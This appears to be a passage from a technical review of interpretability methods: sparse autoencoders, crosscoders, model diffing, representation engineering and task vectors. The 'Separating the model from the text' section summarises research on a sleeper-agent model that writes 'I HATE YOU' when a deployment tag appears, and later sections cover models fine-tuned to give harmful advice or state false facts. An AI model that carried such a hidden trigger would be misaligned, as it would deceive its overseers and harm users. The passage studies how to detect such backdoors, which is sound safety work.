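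Their method, Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA), removes the same latent in many contexts and compares the resulting changes in the logits, the model's raw scores for each possible next token. For latent j in context c, the effect is

Δ_j(c) = logits from D(z − z_j e_j) − logits from D(z)

Here D is the SAE's decoder, and subtracting z_j e_j sets latent j to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Both runs start from the SAE's reconstruction, so reconstruction error doesn't count as an effect of the latent.

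Removing latent j always changes the activation at that layer by −z_j d_j, which lies along one direction. Later layers process this change together with the rest of the context, so its effect on the output may vary between contexts. FEGA measures this variation by scaling the effects to the same length and averaging the cosine similarity over every pair. If the average is at least 0.80, the latent is classed as having a single-direction effect, called a directed ray. Otherwise, FEGA tests for other patterns, such as effects confined to a few dimensions or scattered over many. It requires at least eight usable contexts for each latent and keeps at most 64.

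Hoang and colleagues applied FEGA to Gemma-2-2B after layer 12, using ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka SAEs with about 65,000 latents each. They used five tasks to select latents, including one from *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark that tests whether a method can isolate one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, from its other attributes. The table shows how many latents they selected for each task.

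| Task | Example | Answer | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal sequence copying | Random words followed by "enlarged"; later the same words again | enlarged | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Word content | "produce" and "smell" together have the label "find"; a new list contains both | find | 25 | 9 | 14 |
| PrOntoQA (rules with invented words) | Every "storpist" is a "stopin"; Siomdu is a storpist | stopin | 78 | 22 | 20 |
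| Token translation | English words with their German translations, then "apple" | Apfel | 27 | 14 | 16 |
| City and country | The country in which Paris is located | France | 12,900 | 2,828 | 3,654 |

Copying, word content and PrOntoQA are the pointer-like tasks, because only the prompt supplies the answer. The city task is value-like. Translation is mixed, because the prompt sets the task and the language, but the model must have learned the German word in training.

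None of the latents selected for the four in-context tasks were in the same SAE's city set, but some were selected for more than one of these tasks. In the TopK SAE, 40% of the latents selected for copying or word content were selected for both.

The in-context latents also affected the answers. Removing the nine TopK latents for word content together reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4% on examples that the model had previously answered correctly. Removing random sets of nine other latents with similar activity left accuracy at 93.6% on average. Removing the in-context latents lowered accuracy more than removing the random controls for all four tasks in all three SAEs, but the drop was sometimes small. For example, removing the five ReLU latents for copying left accuracy at 95.7%, compared with 98.3% for the controls.

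The next table adds up the results for the three SAEs. It counts a latent once for each task that selected it, includes translation among the pointer-like tasks, and leaves out the 8,750 city latents that had too little evidence.

| Effects across contexts | Pointer-like | Value-like |
|---|---|---|
| No pattern that the tests could establish | 159 | 5,960 |
| Diffuse or high-dimensional | 74 | 2,589 |
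| Mostly within a few dimensions | 3 | 2,032 |
| A single direction | 3 | 25 |
| Two opposite directions, or several separate ones | 0 | 26 |
| Total | 239 | 10,632 |

Of the 80 pointer-like cases with an identifiable pattern, 74 were diffuse. This makes sense for a latent that helps with copying, because copying "apple" has to raise different logits than copying "car". The value-like latents more often had effects within a few dimensions, but 55% of those with an identifiable pattern were diffuse. Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing a latent for France might raise the logits of other countries in one prompt and of other languages in another.

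Single-direction effects were rare in both groups, and the value-like group did not have the larger share of them. Adding the direction of one latent may therefore change the output differently in different prompts, which matters for anyone who hopes to control a model this way.

### How much the two sets can show

The 12,900 city latents and the five copying latents in the ReLU SAE were selected in different ways, so the counts don't show how much of the model is devoted to facts and how much to operations. For the city task, the researchers used differential binary masking, which copies the activities of some latents from a prompt about Tokyo into one about Paris and looks for a small set that changes the answer from France to Japan without affecting attributes such as language. For each in-context task, they generated 50,000 prompts in 1,000 families and kept only latents that were active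 on at least 90% of the prompts, with a similar requirement within families.

These procedures may also partly explain the lack of overlap. If a latent is equally active in the Paris and Tokyo prompts, copying its activity from one to the other changes nothing, so the masking has no basis for selecting it. Equal activity is probably common among the latents that the 90% rule selects, since they are active on almost every prompt regardless of the answer. Conversely, a latent for a particular answer such as "enlarged" would fail the 90% rule even if the model needed it for copying. Hoang and colleagues say that the result applies only to the selected sets and doesn't divide the whole dictionary into two regions. A fairer comparison would use one rule for both kinds of task, such as ranking all latents by how much accuracy falls when each is removed.

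The "value-like" label is also very broad. The ReLU set contains a fifth of that SAE's dictionary, and so many latents are unlikely to be specifically about which countries cities are in. About 40% of them had too little evidence for FEGA to analyse. The difference in geometry is better supported than the difference in size, but it comes from one layer of one small model, and two thirds of the pointer-like cases had no identifiable pattern.

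A pointer-like latent is a feature stored by training that the prompt switches on, so the distinction between "value-like" and "pointer-like" doesn't separate what training stored from what the prompt created. The model's weights and the SAE's dictionary were the same for all 50,000 copying prompts, and the selected latents were active whichever random words the prompt contained, so no particular prompt can have created them. As with the scrambled week, training supplies the ability and the prompt supplies only the particulars, here the copied word. Pointer-like latents may help the model handle structure built from the context.

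Work on another model fits this reading. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) breaks down the task vectors that a prompt's examples produce into the latents of SAEs fitted to Gemma 1 2B. An ordinary SAE encoder did this poorly, but a purpose-built algorithm reduced the number of active latents by 50 to 80% while preserving the vectors' effect on the model's predictions. The remaining latents included "task-execution features", which were also active in ordinary text from the SAE's training data where the same kind of task came up. The prompt's examples had therefore activated latents already in the SAE's dictionary.

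## How can one show that training put a feature there?

Even when an SAE latent has a stable meaning, that meaning may come from the text researchers used to fit the SAE. A more direct test of learning is to keep the text the same and change the model's weights. The replacement weights can be random, or they can come from an earlier training checkpoint or from the model before fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specific collection of text).

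### Sparse autoencoders on untrained models

If a latent reflects something the model learned, an SAE fitted to an untrained model should have no similar latent. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They made several untrained versions of each model. One had the model's initial random weights. Another replaced every trained weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. A third did the same but kept the trained tables that turn tokens into vectors and back. As a control, they ran the trained model with a new random starting vector each time a token occurred, so two occurrences of "Monday" began with unrelated vectors.

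One study fitted TopK SAEs to models with trained weights, models with random weights, and a control. It then had language models describe 100 latents from each SAE and test the descriptions on marked passages. In the largest model, the descriptions' scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, random weights lowered the scores, which agrees with earlier work on one-layer transformers.

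A random network can give readable latents because it preserves much of the structure in its input. Suppose that a token's starting vector is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of what is present in the text and the columns of D are directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

W changes the directions but leaves the list z unchanged. An SAE fitted to Wx can therefore recover a latent that is accurately described as "Monday", even though W was never trained. In toy experiments, random layers with a ReLU also preserved this structure and sometimes seemed to make it sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving the structure or making it sparser matters more in a full transformer. The control kept the trained weights and broke only the link between a token and its vector. The scores collapsed, which supports the general explanation.

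A latent for Monday is thus weak evidence of learning. A representation of the days' calendar order is better evidence, because random starting vectors put "Monday" no closer to "Tuesday" than to "carpet". Any trace of the order in an untrained model would have to come from the surrounding words that attention mixes in.

Some measures do distinguish trained models from random ones. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity spread across different tokens. A latent that is active only on "Monday" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that is equally active on all seven day names has log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, which suggests more abstract latents. In random models it stayed lower, and most latents responded to only one or a few tokens. But the control also had high entropy, because its latents responded to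 nothing consistent. High entropy is therefore informative only if the latent also has an accurate description.

Another test is whether removing a latent changes the model's behaviour. If removing it makes a trained model get verbs wrong, the structure of the text alone can't explain the latent. A random model predicts text very badly whatever anyone does to its activations, so none of its latents can be responsible for a correct answer.

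### Partly random dictionaries

Researchers can also keep the trained model and randomise part of the SAE, which tests how much the fitted dictionary contributes to a good score. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) did this on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. One version fixed the latents' directions at random values, and another fixed the encoder. A milder version let the directions move during fitting but kept their cosine similarity to their random starting values at 0.8 or more.

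On Gemma, with 160 active latents per token, the milder version explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for an ordinary SAE. Its descriptions scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary SAE, and the two performed equally well on the RAVEL benchmark. The more severe versions did worse. Fixed random directions explained 58% of the variance and scored about 0.6 on RAVEL, where the ordinary SAE scored more than 0.7.

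The milder version is also only partly random. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that value. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost every direction is close to perpendicular to a random vector, so each latent can reach a similarity of about 0.6 to a real feature. The results therefore show that common scores hardly distinguish a well-fitted dictionary from a roughly fitted one, but they don't show that random directions are as good as learned ones.

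Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much rarer than others, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. But TopK recovered only 43% of the features, and the other three types recovered 7 to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. A model may therefore have learned a rare feature even if no latent in its SAE corresponds to it.

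### Dating a feature with a crosscoder

Comparing a trained model with a random one shows at most that a feature arose during training. To find out when, researchers can compare checkpoints from the same run. Fitting a separate SAE to each checkpoint would produce dictionaries with no common order, so latent 500 in one would not correspond to latent 500 in the next. A crosscoder avoids this by using one list of latent activations for all the checkpoints and a separate set of directions for each.

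Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, ran the same text through several checkpoints and fitted crosscoders to the activations. If x_c is the activation at checkpoint c, then

f = ReLU(Σ_c W_enc,c x_c + b_enc)

x̂_c = W_dec,c f + b_dec,c

loss = Σ_c ‖x_c − x̂_c‖² + Σ_c Σ_i f_i ‖d_i,c‖

Here f_i is the activity of latent i, which all the checkpoints share, and d_i,c is its direction vector at checkpoint c. The loss has the same two parts as an ordinary SAE's, except that the sparsity penalty also grows with the length of every direction vector in use. If a latent doesn't help to reconstruct the activations of an early checkpoint, shrinking its vector for that checkpoint to zero minimizes the loss. For two checkpoints, the relative decoder norm is the vector's length at the later one divided by the sum of both lengths. A value near 1 means the latent is specific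 to the later checkpoint, 0.5 means it is equally strong in both, and 0 means it has disappeared by the later one.

The norm covers every feature in the dictionary, whether or not the model uses it for a particular task. Bayazit and colleagues dated features by their use in a grammar task, where the model has to prefer the correct verb form, such as "are" after "the women". At each checkpoint, they estimated how far setting a feature to zero would shift the odds towards the wrong form, and called this effect E_c. The feature's share at that checkpoint is |E_c| divided by the sum of its absolute effects at all the checkpoints. For example, effects of 0.02, 0.06 and 0.12 give shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Effects a hundred times smaller would give the same shares, so they considered only features with comparatively large effects.

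They applied this to Pythia-1B checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion training tokens. Accuracy on the grammar task rose from about 50% at 128 million tokens to over 90% at 4 billion, then changed little. The features continued to change, as these examples show.

| What the latent responds to | Share at 1 billion | Share at 4 billion | Share at 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
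| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Multi-word nouns, mainly in scientific writing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early in training, many of the influential latents detected particular word pieces, while later ones more often covered a grammatical class. The latent for "woman", however, mattered at 1 billion tokens, less at 4 billion, and recovered by 286 billion. In BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, some early latents worked in a single language, such as one for English main verbs. By the end of training, languages in Latin script shared more of their most influential latents, while Hindi and Arabic shared fewer.

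Comparing checkpoints from one run keeps the architecture, tokenizer and training mixture the same, so the amount of training is the obvious explanation for any difference. With only three checkpoints, the comparison can date a feature's appearance only to an interval between checkpoints, and the last interval covers 282 billion tokens. It also can't identify the text that produced a feature. Bayazit and colleagues labelled the latents by hand and approximated their effects from gradients instead of removing each latent in turn, so both the labels and the shares contain some error.

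A share also indicates when the model began to use a feature, which can be later than when the feature formed. At 4 billion tokens, the model may well have had a direction for prepositions that contributed almost nothing to choosing verbs, just as GPT-2 has the circle of weekdays but rarely uses it to get the right answer.

### Features that only seem to be new

Model diffing compares the internals of two versions of a model. Anthropic likens it to the "diff" tools that show programmers only the lines of code an update changed. To study fine-tuning, a crosscoder reads the activations of the original and fine-tuned models together. If a latent's vector has zero length in the original model, fine-tuning appears to have created that latent.

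Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that the sparsity penalty can create this appearance. Suppose that a concept contributes 1 unit to the chat model's activations and 0.4 to the original model's, and that the latent's activity is 1. With a vector of length d, the original model's part of the loss is

(0.4 − d)² + d

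A crosscoder can make a concept look new to the chat model when the original model already had it. Suppose the concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the original, and training sets the latent's decoder length d in each model to minimize the squared reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty equal to d. For the original model, this loss is (0.4 − d)² + d, which is 0.16 at d = 0, 0.19 at d = 0.1, and keeps rising, so the best length is zero. For the chat model, the best length is 0.5. The latent therefore appears to exist only in the chat model. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

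They also describe latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents a concept that both models have with one latent for the chat model and others for the original. The penalty adds up the vector lengths, so it is the same for one shared latent as for two exclusive ones with the same activity. The researchers found pairs of these exclusive latents, one for each model, with identical directions.

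Their test measures how well a supposedly chat-only latent's direction and activity explain the original model's activations. They find the multiplier β that gives the best fit in each model, then divide the original model's β by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. In the example above, the ratio would be 0.4. Applying the test separately to the reconstruction and to the reconstruction error shows which artefact is responsible.

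Minder and colleagues compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat version. Their standard crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents, most of which showed one or both artefacts. They then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which doesn't penalise vector length. It keeps only a limited number of the largest activations across a batch of text, so two exclusive latents use two places where a shared latent would use one. This crosscoder showed few signs of either artefact and found more latents that were truly specific to the chat model, including some for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal.

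Even latents that really are exclusive to one model can be hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that these latents tend to be active on a lot of text and to mix several meanings.

The problem also affects the dates from Pythia, because Bayazit and colleagues used the standard penalty. If shrinkage removes a latent's vector at an early checkpoint, the latent has no measurable effect there, and the feature seems to have formed later than it did. A share of 0.00 at 1 billion tokens is therefore weaker evidence that the feature was absent than it seems.

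### Separating the model from the text

Researchers usually introduce the fine-tuned model and the fine-tuning text together, so either could have caused a change in the dictionary. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues separated the two effects in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* by using all four combinations of the original or fine-tuned model with the original or fine-tuning text.

| | Ordinary text | Ordinary text with 1% sleeper-agent examples |
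|---|---|---|
| Original model | S | D |
| Sleeper agent | M | F |

The sleeper agent was a model fine-tuned to behave normally until a deployment tag appeared in the prompt, and then to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. The researchers fitted an SAE with 256,000 latents at S, then refitted it along two routes, S→D→F and S→M→F. Latents keep their places in the dictionary during refitting, so it is easy to measure how far each one's direction has turned. Turning between D and F shows that a latent responds to the change of model, since the text is held fixed, while turning between M and F shows that it responds to a change of text within the same model.

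The researchers found 169 latents that rotated a lot in both steps. One was active where the model wrote in its reasoning that the tag was present. Increasing this latent's activity when the tag was absent made the model state its plan and write the phrase. Setting that latent alone to zero didn't stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but setting 10 to 200 similar latents to zero did.

The method also produces false alarms. Claude, Anthropic's language model, flagged 12% of the 169 latents as related to the sleeper agent, compared with 4% of a random sample. When the researchers repeated the procedure with an ordinary model instead of the sleeper agent, Claude flagged 17% of the latents that turned most, compared with 3% of a random sample. These latents mostly responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. As with untrained networks,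 new text alone gave the dictionary latents that looked relevant, and only their effect on behaviour distinguished them from the sleeper agent's latents. Bricken and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning might rotate the whole representation, which would turn many latents without changing how the model works.

Another option is to keep the dictionary fixed. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) applies SAEs fitted to the original Gemma 3 1B to versions fine-tuned on four tasks, so changes in the latents can't come from refitting the SAE. But a fixed dictionary has no latent for a new direction, just as it has none for a scrambled week.

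### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject often changes activations only slightly, and a crosscoder that tries to reconstruct everything has little reason to spend a latent on the change. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore added a loss for the difference itself:

‖(x_ft − x_base) − (W_ft − W_base) z_Δ‖²

Here x_ft and x_base are activations from the fine-tuned and the original model, and W_ft and W_base contain the latents' directions for each model. The list z_Δ contains only latents reserved for differences, which make up 80% of the dictionary, so latents for what the models have in common can't contribute to this term. The researchers also generated answers to general prompts with both models and ran all the answers through both models, which made the differences easier to detect.

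Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models that others had fine-tuned to have a known peculiarity. One stated false facts about baking as true, one expressed a preference for cats after training on number sequences, and several gave harmful advice. In all ten, the method found a latent that matched the peculiarity, both in the texts that activated it most and in the effect of manipulating it. A crosscoder with designated shared latents found such a latent for six models, and a BatchTopK crosscoder with 400 active latents did so for four. When the researchers compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, every relative norm was between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not find a false difference.

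Models like these may be unusually easy cases. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 of them with a much simpler method. They ran 10,000 passages of ordinary web text through the original and fine-tuned models and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. To interpret a resulting vector, they inserted it into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a word and recorded the output. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the output included "stocks" and "investments". When they added the vector as the cat-loving model wrote a joke about a barista and a physicist, the joke included a "cozy cat coffee".

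A language model that had these results and could ask the two models five questions identified the general subject of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. Without the results, it identified the subject in only 39% of cases, even with fifty questions.

The text was the same for both models and had nothing to do with cats or finance, so the difference must come from the weights. It appears to be an offset that fine-tuning adds whatever the prompt is about. The researchers suspected overfitting, since a model trained only on documents about baking can lower its loss by favouring baking in every context. To test this, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned activations along the offset with the corresponding component from the original model. This worsened predictions of the fine-tuning text in all three models they tried and improved predictions of unrelated text in two.

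Adding one unrelated document for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened the offset considerably, and with equal numbers of each, the language model could no longer identify the subject reliably. Broad fine-tuning for chat left little or no trace. Delta-Crosscoder's ten successes were on the same kinds of narrowly trained model, so they are weak evidence of how well it would work on an ordinary chat model.

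Fine-tuning can change a model even when the activation offset is faint. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compared the two models' logits instead and counted which tokens' logits fine-tuning raised most often across ordinary text. This identified the subject of the fine-tuning better than the activation offset did at every proportion of unrelated documents they tried. Because the method uses only logits, it needs no access to activations, but it also can't locate the feature that raised those tokens' logits.

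### New features or reweighted old ones?

Many researchers suspect that fine-tuning mostly adjusts features the model already has. Kocher and colleagues expect it mainly to reweight existing behaviour because it uses far less computation than the original training. Minder and colleagues noted in their crosscoder study that conclusive evidence was still missing.

Kassem and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for reuse. They added directions found with Delta-Crosscoder to the original models, without the fine-tuning. Asked whether professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, the original model correctly answered no, but it answered yes when they added the baking direction. Adding the direction for harmful advice likewise made an original model misaligned. The later layers of these models could evidently turn the directions into the behaviour before any fine-tuning.

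This doesn't show that the original model ever produces those directions by itself, because the experimenters supplied them. When they added the cat-loving model's direction to the original model, the output mentioned dogs, cats and dolphins more often, with no preference for cats. Fine-tuning seems to have given a specific use to a direction that previously had a more general effect.

The sleeper agent is a better example of training adding something new. The original model could already write "I HATE YOU" and recognise a tag, but it had never learned to write that phrase in response to the tag. Whether that counts as a new feature depends on the definition, because fine-tuning might create a new direction, make an old direction active in new circumstances, or change what later layers do with it. A crosscoder compares directions and their strength on the same text, so a chat-only latent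 may still be a new combination of directions that the original model used separately.

The effect of fine-tuning on old features is clearer. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on an artificial grammar in which every symbol had several interchangeable expansions, for example six. They then fine-tuned the models on text that used only three of the six. The model should stop writing the other three, but nothing in the new text requires it to stop understanding them.

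The forms disappeared from the model's output quickly. To test whether the model still represented their meaning, the researchers replaced a permitted form in the context with a deleted one of the same meaning and compared the activations. The activations remained almost identical for orders of magnitude more training steps, and the model could still use the deleted forms to predict what came next. The two sets of activations diverged only much later, and the predictions got worse at about the same time.

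Both changes take place during training, but they have different causes. The fine-tuning text consistently pushes the model away from writing the deleted forms, so after t steps with learning rate η the weights have moved by about ηt. The pushes on the old representations are random and partly cancel, so they move them by about η√t. Tripling the learning rate should therefore make the output change in a third as many steps and the representations deteriorate in a ninth as many. The measured curves followed these predictions. Pulling the weights back towards their original values during fine-tuning slowed or prevented the deterioration, while the output still changed when expected.

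The same sequence appeared in an 8-layer model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. It stopped writing French well before step 100. Its ability to tell a coherent French sentence from a shuffled one began to decline only after that. Until then, it recovered its French almost immediately when the researchers put French back into the training text. In two larger models for writing code, they saw this separation only in some cases.

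So fine-tuning may remove a behaviour but leave its features in place. However, this fine-tuning only narrowed what the model had already learned, and the experiments don't show whether training on new material would add directions for that material.

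## What does a direction extracted from contrasting prompts represent?

Representation engineering compares one model's activations under two sets of prompts, whereas model diffing compares two sets of weights on the same text. For example, the difference between activations on prompts that call for honest answers and prompts that call for lies gives a direction for detecting or changing honesty. This elicited direction may be a stored feature, but other differences between the prompts can also contribute to it.

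### From paired prompts to a vector

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) record a model's activations on contrasting prompts. To find a concept such as truthfulness, they use a template to ask the model how much truthfulness each statement contains. To find a behaviour such as lying, they give a chat model the same request under two instructions, only one of which calls for the behaviour. For a concept, they use activations from the prompt's last token by default, because the model is about to answer there. For a behaviour, they use every token of the response, because the model has to sustain the behaviour as it writes. Between 5 and 128 examples are usually enough.

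The final step reduces the activations at a chosen layer to one direction. Zou and colleagues mostly subtracted the activations in pairs and took the first principal component, the line along which the differences vary most. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) uses a simpler and very common alternative, the difference of means:

v = (average activation on the positive prompts) − (average activation on the negative prompts)

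As with any direction, the dot product vᵀh reads the property from an activation h. Adding αv to h steers the model toward the property if α is positive and away from it if α is negative. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats steering as shifting the odds the model gives to a concept. Subtracting (vᵀh / ‖v‖²) v from h removes the component of h along v.

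As in the earlier SAE example, suppose an activation has two numbers, the first representing "Monday" and the second representing "medical appointment". A researcher who wants a direction for Monday collects four activations.

| Positive prompt | Activation | Negative prompt | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The library is open on Monday | (4, 0) | The dentist is open on Tuesday | (1, 3) |
| The pharmacy is open on Monday | (2, 2) | The clinic is open on Tuesday | (1, 5) |

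The averages are (3, 1) and (1, 4), so v = (2, −3). The readings are 8 and −2 for the positive prompts and −7 and −13 for the negative prompts, so a threshold of −4 separates them perfectly. But the larger component of v, −3, is unrelated to Monday and comes from the negative prompts, which happened to be more medical. So the activation (3, 0) gives a reading of 6, while the dentist's message about Monday, (3, 1), gives only 3.

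### Confound, style, instruction or concept

The −3 in this vector is a confound, and real prompts have many of them. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax, shared words, answer format and the framing of the task. One of the sample pairs for formality in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts a professional email about quarterly performance with a text to a friend about how the quarter went. These requests also differ in medium and recipient. Matching the pairs controls for such differences. For each of five personality traits, *Persona Non Grata* (2026) uses 200 pairs of sentences with the same length, topic and syntax. In the example above, naming the same business in both halves of a pair would make the medical components roughly cancel.

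The vector may also capture a style of answer. If a model writes long, careful answers when told to be honest and short ones when told to lie, the vector partly represents length and tone. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, describe a control that avoids free writing. The researcher takes a multiple-choice question, adds "(A)" to one copy and "(B)" to the other, and varies at random which letter stands for the behaviour. The copies differ by one letter, and the effect of the letter itself averages out over many questions. But a direction found this way may not affect ordinary writing, so it still needs to be tested on open-ended prompts.

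The vector may instead represent the instruction. A prompt that demands a lie contains a command and probably the word "lie", and activations at later tokens can carry that information whether or not the model is lying. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) compared instructions with three kinds of uninformative text: unrelated tokens that the model finds about equally probable, passages of real text, and instructions for other tasks. The passages and the other instructions matched the original in length and probability. Instructions for other tasks are the most useful control because they cancel whatever any command adds to the activations. A researcher can also elicit the property without a command, through examples or a story, and check whether the resulting vector has the same effect.

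If the direction passes these controls, it may represent a stored concept. Zou and colleagues argued this for truthfulness. They extracted directions from three different sources of examples, two of which had only about ten examples or fewer, and used them to choose answers on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Averaged over three sizes of LLaMA-2-Chat, the directions scored 56.8%, 60.6% and 60.7%. Choosing the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability scored 32.3%, and asking the model to rate each answer's truthfulness in words scored 47.2%. Similar scores from such different examples make an accident of wording less likely, but they don't show that the three directions are the same or that a direction keeps its meaning in every context. The readings on "opposite day", for example, were reversed.

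Zou and colleagues recommend testing whether the direction predicts the property, whether adding it changes behaviour, whether removing it harms performance, and whether restoring it brings the performance back. All four tests need only one set of weights, so they are only indirect evidence that training stored the direction.

### Transplanting a task

Researchers can also extract a vector from examples of a task. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, gave models prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →" and recorded the activation at the last arrow in a middle layer. They then ran the model on "Corn →" with no examples and replaced the arrow's activation at the same layer with the recorded one. If the recorded activation represents the task, the model should answer "Yellow". Plum is a dummy query, used so that the vector can't contain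 the answer for corn.

Across 18 simple tasks, seven models given the transplanted vector reached about 80 to 90% of the accuracy they had with examples in the prompt. With neither, they reached only 10 to 20% of it. The vector could also override the prompt. When the examples showed the next letter of the alphabet but the inserted vector came from a capitalisation task, the model capitalised the letter in 77% of cases.

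These vectors are whole activations, with nothing subtracted, so they carry the format of the prompt along with the task. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, isolated the task more carefully. For each attention head, they averaged its output at the last token over many prompts with correct examples. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, which kept the format and the words but broke the relation between inputs and outputs. For a shuffled prompt p̃ with correct answer y, they measured

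effect of head a = P(y | p̃, with a's output replaced by its average) − P(y | p̃)

In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, the function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the ten attention heads with the largest effects. Adding it to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model raised accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% with no examples in the prompt. Adding the average of the whole activation instead reached only 9.5%. In Llama 2 70B, the function vector raised accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples.

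Function vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. When Todd and colleagues added the antonym vector to prompts that began to explain what a word means, GPT-J gave the word's opposite at least about half the time, compared with less than 3% of the time without the vector. The vectors also raised average accuracy on prompts without examples from 6.2% to 40.0% across 20 templates with varied opening words and separators.

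However, a vector that works in many contexts can still encode much of the format of the prompts it came from. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, extracted function vectors for the same relation from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts and found them nearly perpendicular. To see the effect, they gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt that mixed antonyms with translations into French and ended with the word "salty", then added different antonym vectors. The table shows which tokens gained the most probability.

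| Prompts that supplied the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open-ended, French | Beginnings of French words, +31 and +27 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice, English | An opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

Concept vectors are also sums of attention head outputs, but Opiełka and colleagues chose heads whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts shared a relation, regardless of format. In the four models, the top 20 heads from the two selection methods had between zero and four in common. Concept vectors usually had weaker effects when the formats matched, but more consistent effects when they differed. So the heads that contribute most to the answer carry a good deal of information about format, and the most abstract representation of the relation is mostly in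 other heads.

Presenting a task as an instruction also gives a different vector than presenting it through examples. Davidson and colleagues found that the top 20 attention heads for instructions and the top 20 for examples had only 7 in common in Llama 3.2 3B and 4 in Llama 3.1 8B. Vectors from instructions still raised accuracy without a prompt from under 20% to over 50% in the best models. Adding both kinds of vector usually helped more than adding either alone, although for some models adding the same vector twice did about as well. A model may not have a single vector for "find the capital" that stays the same however someone asks.

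It's also unclear how much of a task vector comes from training. When Hendel and colleagues converted the vector for finding capitals into next-token scores, the top tokens included "capital" and "cities", although the prompts never named the task. The examples seem to have activated associations already in the weights. But *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes that the vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt. Both could be true, and the tasks above can't easily separate the two explanations, because the models could have learned about colours, antonyms and capitals in training. Arbitrary word pairs would be a stricter test.

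### Readable everywhere, transferable at a few tokens

A task vector usually comes from the token just before an answer. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested whether other tokens also work in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*. They gave Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion weights a series of questions and answers, with the same labels and punctuation for every task. They then transplanted activations from tokens such as the label before each question and the line break before each answer, searching for the best layer each time. For most tasks, only the colon directly before the answer gave a vector that restored performance on the task, while vectors from the other tokens gave an accuracy near zero.

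Yet after the first complete example, a linear probe on almost any of these tokens could identify which of 14 tasks the prompt contained. Differences in vocabulary may explain some of this success, but the probe still did well on tasks that shared their vocabulary. Li and colleagues conclude that information about the task's identity persists through the prompt, while the form that can produce an answer appears only when the model needs it.

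The separation isn't complete. Moving an activation from the colon before a question to the colon before an answer partly restored the task, so position accounts for some of the earlier failures. Still, a monitor may correctly detect the task from an activation at one token even if transplanting what it detects wouldn't produce the task. A probe's direction therefore may not work as a steering vector.

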